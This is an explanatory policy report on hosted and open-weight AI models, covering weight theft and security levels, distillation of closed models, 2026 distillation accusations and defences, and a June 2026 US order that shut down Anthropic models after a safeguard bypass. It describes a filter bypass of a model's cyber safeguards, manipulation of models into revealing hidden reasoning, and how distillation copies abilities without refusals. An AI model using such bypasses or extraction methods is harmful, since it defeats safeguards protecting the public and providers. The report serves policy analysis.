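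AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls a closed provider's privacy promises "parchment guarantees", because customers have to trust the company to keep them. People who run a model on their own machine don't need these promises, but anyone who uses an open-weight model through a host does.

A company can also change or remove a hosted model while people depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many paying users complained, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. It will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so approved customers have to move their work to another model. Anthropic's measures against copying will break software built by a small number of its customers. Someone who downloads a model can keep the old version for as long as their hardware lasts.

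Decisions about access can be difficult to appeal. OpenAI removed Daybreak access from some individual users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

People who are denied access because of their country may have no individual decision to appeal. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, though it planned to add foreign partners. A hospital in a country that neither company serves can't get access to their models by proving that it is honest. It could still use an open-weight model, though probably a weaker one.

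## Can closed models be stolen or imitated?

A company can control access to a hosted model's abilities only while nobody else has the weights or an equally good model. Others can steal or leak the weights, which gives them an exact copy. They can also train a model on the hosted model's answers, which gives them a partial imitation, or develop a model of similar ability independently. Imitation is far more common than known leaks, and together with independent development it has kept the lead of closed models down to months.

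### What a thief would get

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would get the result of that spending. To use the model, they would need only its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which they might be able to work out from the weights, and hardware to run it on. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

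A stolen model is as easy to misuse as an open-weight one. But the thief gets no later versions, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. So a theft might give the model to only one more party.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

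| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

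A developer's security level can fall even if its defenses stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the Washington think tank IFP for a national effort to reach the top level, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Reaching the top level takes years because it requires special buildings and hardware.

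The size of the largest models makes them harder to steal. If a developer limited the data leaving its servers to 1 megabit per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take nearly five months to copy out. Anthropic described such a limit in May 2025, when it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4. It said the new standard should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers it is meant to stop.

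Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale to set its targets. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Companies do not disclose the level they have reached, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4.

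By 2024, RAND's team knew of one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a company can protect weights it never shares. The small number of known leaks is also weak evidence that theft is rare, because a competent spy would not announce a theft and the victim might not notice it.

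### How distillation works

Distillation requires no access to the weights. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, points out that it therefore gets around the defences companies have built against theft. The stronger model is usually called the teacher and the model in training the student. The process has four or five steps:

1. The developer of the student chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of tasks that need it.
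2. The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves its answers.
3. Software discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.
5. In some projects the student then writes its own answers, the teacher grades them, and further training makes highly graded answers more likely.

In the fourth step, the student calculates a probability, p, for each token the teacher wrote, given the task and all the earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log p over the answer. A token the student gave a 20% chance adds 1.61 to the sum, and one it gave an 80% chance adds 0.22. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would.

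AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

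That is very little text. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, the whole set had 21.5 million tokens. Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion, over 800,000 times as many. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, mainly because the student model has already been pretrained.

Distillation also saves the student model much trial and error. A model learning a hard problem by itself might succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and it learns from each attempt only whether the final answer was right. A teacher model that can already solve the problem provides a worked solution immediately, and the student learns from every token. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

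Distillers still need a capable student model and the chips to train it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power is available.

### What the student learns and what it misses

Distillation works best for a well-defined skill with many examples. It transfers broad knowledge poorly, because the student model is trained only on the teacher model's answers to particular questions. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They learned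 its style much better than its accuracy. The largest model had 13 billion weights, so a stronger student would probably learn more.

A model's chain of reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller, and providers usually hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI trained student models for coding and defensive security work, some on exact reasoning and others on summaries. Those trained on the exact reasoning did better, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

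Distilled models often lack the original model's safeguards, because whoever trains them collects the original's useful answers and has no reason to collect its refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models can have dangerous abilities without the original protections. The developer of a distilled model could add its own safeguards, but they would cost extra.

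### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by linking accounts that sent similar prompts or shared payment methods and network addresses.

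The data would have been cheap, at about $500,000 for all 16 million exchanges if each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The US government made broader accusations on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies, which cover electronic intelligence, cyber defence and federal law enforcement, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI work.

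Some details in the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates they give are wrong. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for at most about five weeks before K3's release, so its answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

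Chinese researchers have openly described some distillation. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distil their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about breaking those terms and using false accounts. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could be theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against real theft but made no specific commitment.

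Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US companies have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. Unlike the developers of closed models, the Chinese developers published their weights for others to use.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

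The three agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much it improved their models. Some of the progress must have other causes. For instance, Kimi K3 uses an unusual form of attention in most of its layers, which Moonshot could not have learned to build from Claude's answers. But Anthropic says Moonshot targeted skills including coding and the use of software tools, which are also among Kimi's strengths.

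To settle the question, someone would have to train K3 again without the American data and compare the two versions. Only Moonshot could do this, and it has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic and the US government also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with these companies and both want to keep advanced chips from them. Distillation seems most likely to be one important factor among several, but nobody has published a measurement of its share.

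### Making answers harder to copy

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to the amount of Claude's reasoning they extracted.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to customers' software, which returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. The new measures include checking that the earlier conversation is unchanged when the reasoning comes back, and preventing an account from using reasoning from an unrelated account.

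The check also affects honest developers, whose programs may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the tools Claude can use halfway through a task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that such a program may now get an error message. The developer can rewrite the program or let Anthropic drop the affected reasoning, in which case Claude continues without it and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. The check applies to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but only to newer accounts on several other models. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything.

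OpenAI has taken similar steps. On 30 September, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by early July. The operators had manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing hidden reasoning, but had not broken its encryption or reached stored conversations. In November, *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out OpenAI's use of model training, filters, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

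The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers get, to make them less useful for training. This could harm customers whom the provider suspects by mistake, because they may not notice slightly worse answers as they would an error message.

Even a 99% cut might leave distillers with enough data to be useful. A campaign of 3.4 million exchanges would shrink to 34,000, still three times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. And although a company can hide its model's reasoning, it can't stop customers from saving the answers it sells them.

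### Independent development

Other developers can also build their own model with the same ability, however secure the original weights are. Students did this with GPT-2 within months. Such models have different weights and may have different weaknesses, but they are equivalent for many purposes. Of the three routes, this one needs the most computing power, and it also requires skilled people and data.

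A developer can slow its rivals by keeping its methods secret, but methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some useful ideas fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Protecting them against the strongest state attackers could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would also slow the developer's own research.

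People steal methods as well. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Much knowledge also spreads legally, through research papers and employees who change jobs. A successful product also helps rivals by showing them what is possible.

### How long secrecy lasts

A theft could end a developer's lead over the thief the same day. The other two routes take longer. The best available measure of that delay is the gap between closed and open-weight models, which is about four months on average and six to seven in cybersecurity. The gap probably overstates how long a rival takes to catch up, because a rival can use a model privately before publishing it. But it also leaves out models that closed developers haven't released, so the true delay may be longer.

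These figures combine distillation and independent work, so they do not show how long secrecy would last without distillation. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but it does not estimate the gap without it. The new defences may provide a rough test. If they work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI report, and distillation is the main reason for China's progress, the gap should widen during 2027. If it stays at about four months, independent development probably matters more than Washington thinks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, too soon to count as evidence either way.

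## Can a government cut off a hosted model?

A provider can switch off a hosted model at any time, so a government with power over the provider can have the model switched off. The US government did this in June 2026, when an export control order led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within hours. The order rested on the doubtful legal claim that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server amounts to exporting it.

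### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the scheme was voluntary and that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before launching it on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

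Officials then learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

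Anthropic disabled both models for everybody that evening. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because a German engineer on a work visa in Chicago has the same kind of network address and billing details as an American colleague. Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) raises the problem that many people also used Fable through other companies' software. An American customer's account could therefore carry requests from foreign staff. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose.

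Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available, but a product that depended on Fable could stop working until its owner switched models. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, and many of them still had to wait. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

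### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not say what evidence he had. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

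Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. As the company understood it, the method mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. It had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a fault like this, no leading developer could release anything.

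Anthropic later tested this claim on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every other model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit Fable had supplied, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

The government could still have reasonably worried that, because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who got past Fable's filters might reach Mythos's much greater hacking ability, even if the first person to try found nothing new. Anthropic answered that the filters were deliberately broad, so a user could get some blocked requests through without getting close to the dangerous ones, and it thought Amazon's researchers had done only that. This is plausible, but the company also expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

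Anthropic's case is better supported, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who did the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable's original safeguards as well as the new ones and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has not publicly reconciled the two accounts.

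The order was also an odd response to a faulty filter, because the bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal, whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. Banning foreigners makes more sense as a defence against spies, though a spy could use an American's account.

Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product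 as a weapon can expect a government to believe it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained the new filter against Amazon's technique. It also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) takes these commitments from Lutnick's letter of 30 June.

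Anthropic described its plans in more detail, though some continued earlier work. It promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses of those safeguards and send them its misuse reports before publishing them. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

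The full terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for bringing it back and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Customers also got no promise of notice.

Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes this was to comply with the order. If Anthropic starts collecting this information, it could obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals. That would spare American users, but it would also make such an order easier for the government to impose.

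### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the government publishes a rule specifying which items need a licence for which countries. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

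BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), no earlier letter had been so broad. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not require their approval.

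Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreigner in the world. Such a restriction covers people who are unlikely to be working for military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract.

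Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the first power. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the law requires for identifying an emerging technology.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law can treat giving them information as an export. If a company emails the design of a controlled engine to Berlin, it has exported the design. If it shows the same design to a German engineer in Texas, it has made a "deemed export" to Germany. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The company needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the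 same material there. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

### Is an answer from a server an export?

The deemed-export rule clearly could apply to Anthropic's own staff, because weights are information and a foreign engineer who works with them directly has access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export controls best, though he points out that a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

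Customers, by contrast, never receive the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, therefore asks whether access counts as a "release" of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable to summarise a report learns nothing about the model's weights or source code, so according to the essay, calling this a release would be "a considerable stretch". Access from abroad raises the same problem, because an ordinary export means sending an item out of the country and Fable's weights stay where they are.

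BIS had taken a similar view of other hosted software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the 2014 opinion, the most relevant, BIS concluded that a company does not export software by letting customers use it in the cloud, as long as they do not download it. The opinions dealt with particular cases and were not a complete set of rules, so they do not settle the question for AI. But software companies had relied on them for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

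Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over a network. Most of the bill would be unnecessary if BIS could already do this. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a regulation in November on China's remote access to advanced computing, though renting chips is different from asking a model questions.

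The government has two possible replies. The first is that if a rival can train a model on Fable's answers, which is called distillation, access gives away some of the technology even though the weights never move. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source from it. So not every use of a product is a release just because someone could extract technology from it.

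The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation may be a more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reverse engineering is for software. But distillation takes thousands of answers, so the argument could at most support requiring a licence for bulk collection by rival developers, and is a poor reason to stop a foreign user from asking one question.

The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this could include answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. If Fable gave a foreign user such an answer, that would clearly be a release of controlled technology. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any controlled item the models were needed for. To justify banning every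 answer in order to stop a few, the government would have to show that Fable's filters did not work, a claim Anthropic disputed.

Under the rules as they stood in June, ordinary use of a hosted model was therefore probably not an export. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. A week later the government withdrew the controls. Anthropic had complied and negotiated. Suing might have taken months, and the company would have risked criminal penalties if it had left the models running and lost. A legally weak order can therefore be very effective against a company that has offices, staff and servers within the government's reach.

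Members of Congress have since proposed clearer powers. In July, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models in September. Anthropic supports such a power in principle, if the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

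### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI also limited a release in June, but at the government's request rather than under an order. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes them as government-approved, as do Wingrove and Metz. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) of Reuters report that OpenAI publicly confirmed the government had asked it to hold back the full launch. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and released the model more widely in July.

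There is no sign that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's, so *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) overstates the case when it calls this preview "government-mandated". But after June, it was difficult for a developer to treat a government request like this as optional. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, and Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

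### If the weights had been public

If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, the download would not have included the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. Anyone with enough hardware could have used the model's full hacking ability from the first day, without needing Amazon's bypass.

By the time Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, copies would have been in many countries. Other companies would probably have been hosting the model too, as they did with Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out. Lutnick could have made Anthropic remove the download and close its own service, and he could have sent letters to large American hosts. This would have cut off many people who could not run the model themselves. But hosts abroad could have kept serving it, and a foreign military intelligence service, the user Lutnick was most worried about, would still have had its own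 copy.

The legal case would also have changed. Sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than sending answers does, but the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. An order would have had to come before 9 June to achieve much.

The two sides also could not have ended the dispute as they did if users had downloaded their own copies of Fable. Anthropic got the order lifted partly by adding a filter that every Fable user had to go through, which it could not have imposed on downloaded copies. But Legion's Canadian staff could have kept working by running a copy on their own servers or through a foreign host.

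The order could do little about weights that were already public. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same exploit, and people could download and run Kimi throughout the 18 days that Fable was unavailable. The House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models had the ability he was worried about. If Anthropic's results are right, at least one did, and it stayed available under his order.

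## What can export controls and other laws do about model weights?

Laws can limit which weights a developer sends abroad or publishes, but they do very little about copies people already have. The United States required a licence for the weights of the strongest closed models from January 2025 to November 2026, but never enforced the requirement. China has proposed controls on some exports of AI technology, and the European Union can tell a developer to withdraw a model. Governments have had more success controlling chips, which nobody can copy or download.

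### The American control on closed weights

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, keeps a list of items that need an export licence, each under an export control classification number (ECCN). On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS announced a new entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It was part of a larger regulation on chips and models, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's main reasons, given in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), were that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

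The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as:

operations = 6 × weights in use per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so each training token takes about 624 billion operations. A model of this design would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, roughly nine times as many as Alibaba used for its Qwen2.5 models. A model can therefore be close to the best in the world and still fall below the threshold. Training operations are easy to count before a model is finished, but they are only a rough guide to what it can do.

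Above the threshold, a company needed a licence to send the weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan (BIS, 2025). But companies from the listed countries could receive weights without a licence in most of the world if they stored them securely. For example, a French company could have kept a controlled model in Brazil, but BIS would normally have refused to let a Brazilian company receive the same weights, even at a data centre in France.

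The rule also covered some models that no American had worked on. If a data centre abroad used controlled American chips to produce weights above the threshold, those weights needed a licence. Fine-tuning or quantising them did not remove the requirement.

The rule's security conditions required operators to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely checked API. Even a 1 megabit per second connection would have been fast enough to require this for a file the size of K3's.

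BIS did not restrict ordinary use of hosted models. In its conditions for approved data centres, it stated that API access was not prohibited. It also waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic could have kept working on a controlled model. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos was stricter on both points.

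### Why published weights were exempt

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said that open-weight models were "not subject to controls". One reason was that US export regulations generally do not apply to technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. BIS also judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

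With this exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model privately to one laboratory in India, but not to post it online for everyone, including that laboratory. The rule also specified that its conditions for data centres did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The exemption makes more sense if the aim was to stop theft and private deals, since a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong commercial reason not to give it away.

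Published models also affected the control on closed ones. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model would normally have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence, even though it was above the original threshold. There was little point in keeping a model from a foreign buyer who could download an equally good one. Chinese developers could therefore have loosened an American export control by publishing better models.

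The general exemption for published material has exceptions. In 2020, BIS extended its controls to certain files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make a gun, even when someone posts them online for free. It could try to do the same for published weights, but it would then have to defend the rule against a free-speech challenge.

### Was the rule ever in force?

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, though some accounts treat it as repealed in May 2025.

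In the web version of its announcement, Commerce said it had "announced" the rule's rescission, but in the PDF it said it had "initiated" it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, examined the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026). Commerce told GAO that the announcement only began the repeal process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule counted as a new rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

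Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to finish the repeal by the end of September. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the rule, did not take effect until 19 November. It says the rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission removed ECCN 4E091 from the list.

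For 22 months, therefore, the United States had a control on weights that no company had to worry much about. It was still in the regulations when Lutnick sent Anthropic the June letter, but the letter relied on other powers. The list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Older restrictions on particular buyers and military uses remain, and BIS can still send a developer another letter.

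### China's draft catalogue

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, which gave it a say in any sale of the app to an American buyer. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed another revision, covering 40 technologies in AI, biotechnology and solar power. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

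The draft would ban transferring ownership of intellectual property in some new gene and cell therapies. For AI, the ministry emphasised licensing and said most technologies would remain freely exportable. One of its stated concerns was AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese developer could need permission to install such a model on a bank's servers in Dubai, but not to let the bank use the same model on the developer's own servers. The ministry therefore does not treat hosted access as a technology export, whereas Lutnick's letter did.

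The October draft was milder than some developers might have feared. In July, Reuters had reported that Chinese authorities and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The draft lets the companies keep selling access abroad, which is how they earn foreign revenue.

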